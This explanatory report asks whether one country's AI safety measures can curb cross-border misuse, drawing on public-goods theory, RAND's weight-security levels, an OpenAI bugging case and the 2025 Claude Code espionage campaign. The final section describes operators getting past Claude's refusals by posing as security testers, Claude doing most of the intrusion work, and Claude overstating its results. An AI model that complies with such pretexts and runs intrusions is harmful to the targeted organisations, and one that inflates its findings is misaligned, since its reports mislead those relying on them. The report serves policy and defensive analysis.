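# Can unilateral national AI safety measures protect against cross-border AI misuse?

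## Which AI problems one country can handle alone and which need several

Cross-border misuse of artificial intelligence is harmful use of an AI system in which the developer, the user and the victim are not all in one country. Suppose a fraudster in Portugal uses an American company's chatbot to forge a letter from a Japanese bank, and someone in Osaka believes the letter and transfers their savings. American law applies to the company, Portuguese police can arrest the fraudster, and Japan can require its banks to hold suspicious transfers for a day. No single government can do all three, but any one of them might have prevented the loss.

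A government or company can adopt a unilateral measure, which is a rule or safeguard it puts in place without waiting for others. It can also seek a coordinated measure, which several governments or companies adopt together. Unilateral measures are quicker, but how much they protect against outside threats depends on the kind of problem.

The question matters most for countries that build few AI models of their own. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted as notable, and China produced 24.2%, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Companies often deploy a system far from where they built it, and the harm can occur in a third place.

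### How a model crosses a border

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its value lies in its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers offer their models in two main forms. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and people use it over the internet, so the provider can monitor, refuse or cut off users. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

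A provider keeps the most control when people abroad simply use its model over the internet, because only questions and answers cross the border and the provider can read them. It can close a user's account, but the user may return under another name. Much the same applies when a firm builds an image editor or a companion app on top of a model and sells it abroad. The model stays where it was, but the seller's choices now matter as well as the developer's, and the customers' government can fine the seller.

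Copying weakens that control. In distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities without the developer needing access to the original's weights. A provider that notices in time can stop answering, but it can do nothing about a model the copier has already trained.

Theft and publication both give other people a model's weights. A thief can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publication lets anyone do the same legally, and it is permanent because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

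These routes differ in how many chokepoints they leave. A chokepoint is a step that misuse must pass through and that few actors control, so one of them can block or slow it. The provider of a hosted model controls one. Hardware is another, but it constrains training a model more than running one. Few companies can make specialised AI chips, so the governments with jurisdiction over them have some leverage over anyone who wants to build a frontier model. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and enough for that is available in many countries.

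### What one state can reach

Within its borders, a state can tax, fine and imprison, and it can order an industry to change its practices, usually without paying compensation. *Cross-Cutting Issues* (Barrett, Jacquet and colleagues, 2006), a volume on goods that benefit many countries at once, contrasts these powers with relations between states, where no world government can enforce an agreement and a state joins a treaty only if it chooses to.

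A state's power over AI mostly covers the companies that operate on its territory, the people who live there, the hardware located there and its own market. It can require a developer to test a model before release, prosecute a resident who uses one to commit fraud, make the owner of a data centre find out who is renting the machines, and keep a product off sale.

Two instruments extend that reach abroad. An export control is a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to foreign places or persons. Market access conditions are requirements a foreign company must meet to sell to a state's residents, and a company that wants those customers may find it simplest to meet them everywhere. Export controls are of little use once foreigners can get an equally good product from another supplier, and market access conditions give a government no hold over people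 who sell nothing in its market. For example, a fraudster in Portugal can run a downloaded model on a home computer without an American export licence or access to the Japanese market.

Police investigations also depend on other states' help. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists gaps in AI governance that include the difficulty of cross-border law enforcement and weak methods for tracing AI-generated content between countries. It proposes common procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, modeled on the Budapest Convention, the existing treaty on cybercrime. In the Osaka case, such procedures would let a Japanese officer get the chatbot company's records in days, while the money is still traceable.

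Borders also worsen the mismatch between who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for reducing them. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility for reducing the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Within one country, vulnerable people can at least vote for those who appoint the regulator, but someone in Japan has no such vote when the regulator is in the United States.

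### Four reasons for states to act together

International agreement is slow, so it helps to know which AI problems justify it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a University of Oxford policy paper, is the best-known attempt to identify them. It scores policy areas on four factors that give states a reason to govern jointly.

Cross-border externalities are harms to people in another country who had no say in the decision that caused them. A developer that releases a model with poor safeguards saves money at home, but some of the resulting fraud happens in other countries.

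Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with looser rules to escape stricter ones. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar effect with pollution, where countries that cut emissions raise their own industry's costs and so push dirty production towards countries that do not. Writers at the United Nations University fear that uncoordinated AI rules will end in a race to the bottom. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, notes that countries, as well as companies, use regulation strategically to protect their interests. A government that wants to attract AI firms may leave its rules loose on purpose.

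States differ in their capacity to govern AI. Some have laboratories that can test a frontier model and officials who can interpret the results, but many have neither. If a state cannot enforce a rule, that rule does little to protect its own people or those of neighbouring states.

The last factor is interoperability, the degree to which national rules and technical standards fit together. *Position* (2026), which calls for shared technical protocols for AI governance, gives the example of a system classed as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another. The developer then pays for two assessments, and neither regulator can easily use the other's findings. The paper proposes a common machine-readable description of risk that would underlie national laws without replacing them.

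Dennis and colleagues apply these factors to nine policy areas covering data, computing power and models. They find strong benefits from international governance in five and lower or mixed benefits in the other four.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of governing it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
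| Content provenance | Means of telling where an image, recording or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it fails | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
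| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who may obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

The upper half of the table is intuitive. If one computing provider turns a customer away, the customer can rent from another abroad. A mark that identifies a video as AI-generated is useless to viewers in a country without software to read it. Test results and incident reports can warn of a dangerous model, and that warning is as useful in other countries as in the one that issued it.

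Chip distribution's lower score is surprising, given how much governments quarrel over it. One plausible explanation is that a handful of countries already control supply, so agreement from many others would add little. The ranking measures the gain from acting internationally, so a very important area can still score low. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's partner organisations, recommends national governance or a lighter form of international governance for the four lower-scoring areas.

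Other bodies would classify some of these problems differently. *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists data privacy and cross-border data flows among the matters that might need international regulation, along with AI in warfare, human rights and technical standards. The disagreement over privacy is partly about scope. One country can regulate how a hospital protects its records, but transferring those records to a foreign company involves another country. Because "privacy" covers both, each problem has to be classified separately.

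Coordination also has drawbacks, which Bengio and colleagues weigh against the same four factors. It constrains national sovereignty and can require long negotiations among governments with different priorities and values. It reduces experimentation, because if thirty countries adopt the same rule, nobody finds out whether another would have worked better. It also leaves each country less room to fit its rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. Delay may be the most serious drawback, because AI models change within months and a country that holds back its own rule while it negotiates has no protection in the meantime.

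### Minimum, maximum and sum

The four factors show where states have reason to cooperate, but not how much a country achieves by acting alone. An older idea from the economics of public goods is more useful for that. A public good, such as clean air, is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Because everyone gains from it whether or not they pay, each is tempted to free-ride, that is, to let others pay.

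In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security and illustrated it with a city under attack. If the city has one wall that all the builders work on together, its safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If each builder raises a separate stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest, safety depends on the minimum effort, which economists call a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the maximum effort, which they call best shot.

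Scott Barrett applied the scheme to relations between countries in *Cross-Cutting Issues*, and then in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes the book as arranged along a spectrum, from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each kind. One successful effort is enough to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, down to the last case of endemic disease in Somalia in 1977. The atmosphere responds to the sum of greenhouse gas emissions, wherever they arise.

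Numbers show how much turns on this. Say that three countries put efforts of 9, 2 and 6 into some safeguard.

| Efforts | Minimum (weakest link) | Maximum (best shot) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| 10, 2, 6 (the leader does more) | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 9, 3, 6 (the laggard does more) | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 9, 2, 7 (the middle country does more) | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 0, 2, 6 (the leader gives up) | 0 | 6 | 8 |

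When the leading country goes from 9 to 10, it adds a full point of protection under the maximum and under the sum. Under the minimum, the extra effort helps only if it goes into raising the 2. In a weakest-link problem, the leader's care is therefore not enough, but it is still necessary, because protection falls under every rule if the leader gives up altogether, as the last row shows.

AI problems include examples of all three. If one government pays to repair a flaw in widely used software and publishes the fix, everyone can install it, and a second repair of the same flaw adds nothing. Each arrest of a fraud gang adds to the protection from earlier arrests. Protection against a rare and terrible misuse seems to depend more on the weakest safeguard, since a determined person needs only one model that will help.

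The rules also affect who is willing to pay. Varian gives each party a payoff equal to the value it puts on a working system, multiplied by the probability that the system works, minus the cost of its own effort:

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two parties' efforts, F is their sum, minimum or maximum, vᵢ is what party i would gain from a working system, and cᵢ is party i's cost per unit of effort. Each party adds effort until one more unit would cost it more than it would gain. When F is the sum or the maximum, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the other free-rides. When F is the minimum, neither party gains by exceeding the other's effort, so the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for both.

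In weakest-link problems, a country gains nothing by free-riding if its own neglect harms every country, including itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people who contributed in turn, and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. In Varian's model, if one party moves first under the weakest-link rule, both settle on the highest level that the less interested party is willing to support. A country that starts early can therefore draw others up to that level, but no further. When the outcome depends on the sum of both parties' efforts, the first mover may do nothing and leave the burden to the other.

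Under Barrett and colleagues' simpler test for best-shot goods, a country will probably supply one alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. The United States had enough reason to develop a polio vaccine for its own children, and the rest of the world got the vaccine too. Nobody had a comparable reason to develop vaccines for diseases that afflict only poor countries. By the same logic, a rich state will pay for AI defences it needs itself, and others will benefit, but a fraud filter for a language whose speakers are few and poor may never get funding.

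The scheme needs some caution when it is moved from vaccines to AI, because pure minimum and pure maximum are extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) studies the "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases between them. Fraud letters are probably a weaker-link case. A gang that one chatbot refuses can try the next, but some gangs will not bother, and the next chatbot may write worse Japanese. The lowest safeguard therefore matters most, but the others still provide some protection.

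The other caution is that the simplest public-goods models assume every participant wants the good supplied and only hopes that somebody else will pay for it. A government that uses AI to spy on its neighbours does not want better safeguards against spying. Varian has a separate model for adversaries, in which the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what is at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to keep it from trying again. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to do as much as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. In either case, an agreement would not change what the attacker wants, though it might raise the attacker's costs.

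### A domestic problem and a shared one

A country can act alone when one of its public agencies uses a biased scoring model to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. The model might flag single mothers and immigrants far too often, leading the agency to stop their payments. The agency, the claimants, the courts and the money are all in one country, so the harm stays there, and the agency cannot move abroad to avoid national law. Even if a foreign company built the model, the state needs no other government's permission to refuse to buy it, require a bias test first, or go back to processing claims on paper.

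The case is therefore consistent with the low place of bias mitigation in the ranking by Dennis and colleagues. A country can remedy the bias without foreign help, but such help makes the remedy cheaper. A small state may lack people who know how to test the model, and a shared testing method would save each country from inventing its own.

Several countries need to act when a model can help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. Suppose developers in three countries have models with this ability, and one model has much weaker safeguards than the other two. A person who wants the help will look for that model. If it is open-weight, improving its safeguards later won't change the copies already in circulation. The infection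 may then appear in a fourth country that has no AI developers.

All four factors are strong here. The harm crosses borders, developers and users can both move to where the rules are loosest, few states can run the tests, and one country may not accept another's test results. Barrett and colleagues class defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good because a release anywhere endangers everyone. They expect countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccine, because each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and cannot count on others to stop an attack.

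A partial remedy would still leave a lot of danger. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10% over five years, even if organisations and governments adopted pragmatic mitigations. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate averages personal judgements on a scale that groups very different harms together, so it is better evidence of how worried specialists are than of how often catastrophes will happen.

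One country can do more about the pathogen case than the minimum rule suggests, because the rule applies only to developers able to build a model that poses the risk. While only one laboratory has such a model, its safeguards are the whole defence, and its government can do nearly everything worth doing. That changes as other developers catch up. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, if their costs of effort differ, because each newcomer may have the least reason to take care. The problem can therefore become everyone's responsibility within a year or two, without any change in the law.

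### Full and partial protection

A measure that one country takes alone may be well worth having even if it falls short of full protection, which would mean that nobody could cause the harm in that country by any route. Partial protection means that fewer people can cause the harm, that they need more time, money or skill to do so, or that they do less damage when they succeed. Much argument about acting alone comes from treating protection as all or nothing.

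Hirshleifer's own example of a weakest link supports partial measures. He imagined a low island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it pours in over the lowest dyke, so one lazy neighbour can leave everyone flooded. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a careful owner can also build a dyke along the boundary with the neighbour's property, and so stay dry even if the neighbour's land floods.

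Brooks imagines a square island with two owners, each holding half. Together they could protect the whole island with four sides' worth of dyke. If one owner does not trust the other, that owner must build two sides' worth along the coast and one across the middle. The neighbour is then protected on the inner side and needs only two more along the coast. Building separately therefore takes five sides' worth instead of four, because of the inner dyke.

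Smallpox followed the same pattern. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home on their own before the worldwide campaign began, but they had to keep paying for vaccination as long as smallpox survived elsewhere. By the estimate that Barrett and colleagues cite, eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, and a one-time total of roughly $100 million in outside aid was enough to help poorer countries eliminate the disease.

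A country can protect its own people from AI misuse with domestic defences, such as banks that check unusual transfers, hospitals that patch their software promptly, and stockpiles of medicine. How well these work depends on the harm. A bank can stop a fraudulent transfer no matter which model wrote the letter requesting it. No country can block an epidemic in this way once it has begun, although a vaccine reduces the toll. The effectiveness of a safeguard also depends on the attacker. An opportunist may give up the first time a model refuses a request, while an intelligence service with a budget will try every available model, so the same safeguard can be almost fully effective against the opportunist and barely hinder the intelligence service.

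### Four questions to ask of any measure

Measures as different as an export control and a bank's fraud check can be compared by asking the same four questions about each. Suppose the United States requires its chatbot companies to refuse to write letters in a bank's name.

The rule would stop the fraudster in Portugal who relies on an American chatbot and won't take the time to find an alternative. It would also stop some honest people, such as a bank's own clerk drafting a letter, who should be counted too.

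A national rule does not cover people who use a chatbot from another country or a downloaded model, or gangs that still write their own letters without AI. The share of misuse that takes these routes matters more than the fact that they exist.

Refusals by the best models are most useful during the lead time, the period between when a capability appears in a guarded model and when it appears in one that anyone can obtain. Once a free model writes equally good Japanese, the rule does little more than inconvenience people. A measure can also lose its effect sooner, as users learn to rephrase their requests.

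If developers in other countries refused the same requests, the fraudster would have fewer developers to turn to, which is the weakest-link part of the problem. Portuguese police could stop the fraudster altogether. Japanese banks could block the transfer without any international agreement, and if they did that well, a treaty on bank letters would add very little.

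## Theft of model weights from a laboratory

Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can run it on their own machines, where the provider cannot read conversations or close accounts. The model's trained refusals are part of the stolen weights, but the thief can train it further on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing.

The theft of model weights is hard to undo once a copy is abroad. American police can seize a stolen copy in Ohio, but to seize one on a server in another country they need help from that country's government, which will not give it if it ordered the theft. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the theft, from the laboratory and its own government.

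### What a thief gets and still needs

Current thinking about this problem stems largely from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of the data, research and computing power that make a model expensive to build. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or under $7 per million words.

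The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. A description of the architecture is far smaller than the weights, many more employees have to know it, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

Computing power and skilled staff are bigger barriers to using stolen weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so running the model takes a group of specialised chips and people who can keep them working together. A fraudster with only a laptop could not run it, but an intelligence service could probably do so within days, and a well-funded gang might rent the hardware.

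A thief who lacks the computers or engineers to use stolen weights can still sell them or post them online. If a spy agency keeps its copy secret, the world has one more dangerous user. Weights posted online, however, are as available as those of any open-weight model, and RAND notes that securing the remaining copies then has no value.

A commercial rival may lose interest in stolen weights within a year or two, as the laboratory builds better models. But a stolen model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models have appeared.

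### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each class, RAND drew up a security level that lists the minimum safeguards a laboratory would need to withstand those attackers.

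The table lists each level with its attacker. The staff and budget figures come from the earlier report, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Security level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
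| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

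The levels are cumulative. RAND says a laboratory at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the matching attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations. It says only that a laboratory at level 5 "could plausibly" claim to thwart most operations by its matching attacker. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

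The gap between levels 3 and 4 probably matters most for cross-border theft. A laboratory at level 3 should be able to stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but it cannot be confident of stopping the operations in the fourth row, and the most capable states can each run more than 100 of those a year. Eight of the 38 vectors are feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has never had to think about foreign intelligence services may have no defence against those eight.

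Level 5 was out of reach when RAND published its report. RAND thought that no company could use standard products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, that some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and that laboratories would need help from national security agencies to reach that level. The experts agreed closely about levels 1 and 2 but much less about the top levels. A few thought level 3 safeguards would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Neither group has much evidence, since most such operations never become public.

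### Defences and what they cost

Many of the defences restrict where the weights are kept. A laboratory can keep them on a small number of central servers, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and forbid copies on laptops. RAND treats such restrictions as a precondition for most other measures, because a security team cannot protect copies it does not know about.

Other measures restrict who can access the weights. Researchers can run experiments on a model through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some said the weights could never be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others said such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

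The size of the weights file helps the defender. If a hardware device limits a server's outgoing data to one megabit per second, the server can still send about forty pages of text every second, but a one-terabyte file would take around three months to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects. Others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

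Experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. They overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

The remaining defences deal with people and buildings. A laboratory can screen new staff, guard its data centres, search rooms for unauthorised devices and pay outside teams to try to break in. It needs every kind of defence at once, because even excellent software security does not stop an employee who takes a bribe. Security inside a single laboratory is therefore itself a weakest-link problem.

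The main drawback of stronger security is lost productivity. Levels 1 and 2 are good practice that any careful company might follow. At level 4 the laboratory has to give up a lot of convenience and speed, and at level 5 it has to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection except where customers need the model. A company racing its competitors bears that loss alone, while much of the benefit goes to people abroad, so it has a reason to stop at the level that protects its profits.

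### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A thief can also take the knowledge of how to build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. This knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

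Stolen weights give the thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method doesn't provide a model but can improve every one the thief builds afterwards. The method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so the buyers are mostly large companies and states. It also loses its value once competitors discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

Many insights are small enough to remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which someone could have given away in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak. A laboratory can lock its weights in one room, but its ideas are spread across program code, internal documents, slides, whiteboards and the memories of researchers who may soon join a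 rival, and staff have to discuss them to do their work.

The study extends RAND's framework to this problem with the help of 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and arise because people can pass on an idea by speaking, showing or remembering it. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much without meaning harm. They rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because success depends more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

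The five levels of insight security match the same five classes of attacker. The central principle of insight security is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no employee has all of it.

- At level 1 the laboratory adds little to the ordinary security it already needs for its weights.
- At level 2 teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3 the laboratory sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and runs a programme to detect insiders who misuse their access.
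- At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, and the laboratory restricts foreign travel, remote work and social media.
- At level 5 staff work only at approved secure sites, nobody belongs to two of the top compartments, and some may live on the premises.

Few researchers would accept the last of these ways of living for long, and research often advances when somebody combines ideas from two teams. The experts largely agreed that strong protection works better but has serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the ideas justify those drawbacks, and the answer will differ from one idea to the next. A country that relies on its laboratories' secrets can probably keep them only for a while.

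### Known losses and the OpenAI listening device

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the French company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither is an example of a foreign state stealing weights, but public cases are a poor measure of such thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and such intruders often go undetected for years.

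The best-documented criminal case concerns know-how rather than model weights. In 2024 a grand jury indicted a Google engineer on four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In January 2026 a US court convicted the engineer of taking thousands of pages about Google's AI technology and giving them to China, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

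The October 2026 case at OpenAI concerns an alleged attempt to record conversations. On 30 September, employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where staff often discussed research and product plans. The company concluded that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

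The complaint against the engineer does not allege spying, and prosecutors have not named any foreign government or company he was working for. But in October they told the court that he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Their filing, described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, left open whether he hoped to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

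By mid-November the prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But at a hearing on 24 November, one of them told the judge that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

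Regardless of who planted the recorder or why, it shows that the protections around model weights do little to protect ideas. Encrypting a server and guarding its data centre does not stop someone from hiding a microphone in a meeting room. Employees found this one quickly, after about two days, but a competitor might learn a good deal from two days of executive meetings.

### What laboratories and the US government do about it

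OpenAI's statement about the arrest also said its security programme was designed to protect against "insider risks", "cybercriminals" and "nation states", which span RAND's third, fourth and fifth classes of attacker. The statement describes an aim and does not give a security level or any test results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow many of the lower-level practices, which would still leave them exposed to the attackers in the bottom rows of the table.

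OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to wipe whiteboards after meetings and to use privacy screens on public transport. Mint describes a training scenario in which a friendly parent at a San Francisco playground keeps asking an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such advice costs little and addresses the threat that most worried RAND's experts, but it mainly helps staff who do not want to leak anything.

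A government can provide help that a company cannot easily buy, such as intelligence about attackers and background checks on job applicants. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, offers some of this help. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, and that it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it also tells agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries.

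Protecting laboratories is only part of the memorandum, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents chiefly as a way to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Three days earlier, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI that sets up a voluntary framework for developers. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses that, under the order, none of its provisions may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. A laboratory that wants to reach level 4 can therefore ask for help, but neither the memorandum nor the order forces any laboratory to accept it.

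The leading American laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Homeland Security News Wire reports that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models until the industry objected, and it argues for a published, risk-based vetting system instead. That seems better than a ban, which would shut out a large part of the workforce and do nothing about American citizens who take bribes or talk carelessly. But someone who passes vetting can still change loyalties after being hired.

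### When one laboratory's security protects everyone

A short calculation shows how much one careful laboratory can achieve. Suppose that five laboratories hold equally dangerous models, that each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that one theft is enough to cause the harm. If p₁ to pₙ are the laboratories' separate risks, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

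Each bracket is the chance that one laboratory gets through the year without a theft. The product of the brackets is the chance that every laboratory does, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one has its weights stolen.

| Situation | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Five laboratories, each at 10% | 41% |
| One cuts its risk to 1%, four stay at 10% | 35% |
| One cuts its risk to zero, four stay at 10% | 34% |
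| Three cut their risk to 1%, two stay at 10% | 21% |
| All five cut their risk to 1% | 5% |
| Only one laboratory has the capability, at 10% | 10% |
| Only one laboratory has the capability, at 1% | 1% |

If five laboratories have the same capability and each independently faces a 10% annual risk of theft, one that cuts its own risk to 1% lowers the chance of at least one theft by only about six percentage points. The cut makes a difference only in years when none of the other four is robbed, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Perfect security at that laboratory would lower the total risk by less than one further point. If it were the only laboratory with the capability, the same cut from 10% to 1% would remove nine tenths of the risk.

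The 10% and 1% are invented for illustration, and the formula assumes that thefts are independent, which may not be true. For example, all five laboratories might use the same flawed software. In the extreme case where one flaw exposes them all together, the chance of a theft somewhere is 10%, and it stays at 10% if only one laboratory repairs the flaw, because a thief can still steal from the other four.

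Attackers can also change targets. If a spy agency gives up on the careful laboratory and puts all of its effort into a neighbour, the neighbour's risk might rise from 10% to 19%. The total risk would then be about 42%, slightly higher than before any laboratory improved its security. In that case, the careful laboratory would still protect its own secrets, but the public would be no safer.

The row with three laboratories shows what a single government might add. If three of the five were in the United States, American help or rules could roughly halve the risk without a treaty. Reducing it from 21% to 5% would also require protecting the other two, which would take the cooperation of the countries they are in. That could be difficult if one country's spies are the other's main worry, although both would have reason to keep weights away from criminals. RAND adds that weights are much harder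 to protect in a laboratory whose country's intelligence services operate against domestic companies.

One laboratory's security therefore protects everyone as long as no other laboratory has the dangerous capability and nobody can download a model that has it. That security has to be in place before training ends, because a thief needs to succeed only once. RAND warned that some measures at the highest security level would take years to build.

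## Foreign spies using a US company's model: the 2025 Claude Code campaign

A foreign intelligence service can use a model as a customer, without stealing its weights. In 2025 a group of hackers used Claude Code this way. Claude Code is a programming tool in which Anthropic's Claude model writes software and runs commands. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Because the hackers used a hosted model rather than their own copy, Anthropic could study the attack and close the accounts.

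### The campaign and Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source on the case. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

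Human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The operators got past Claude's trained refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences.

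The model often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the other tools were ordinary security-testing programs that anyone can get. The group itself mainly contributed the software that connected those tools to the model, which suggests that other groups could copy the method fairly easily.

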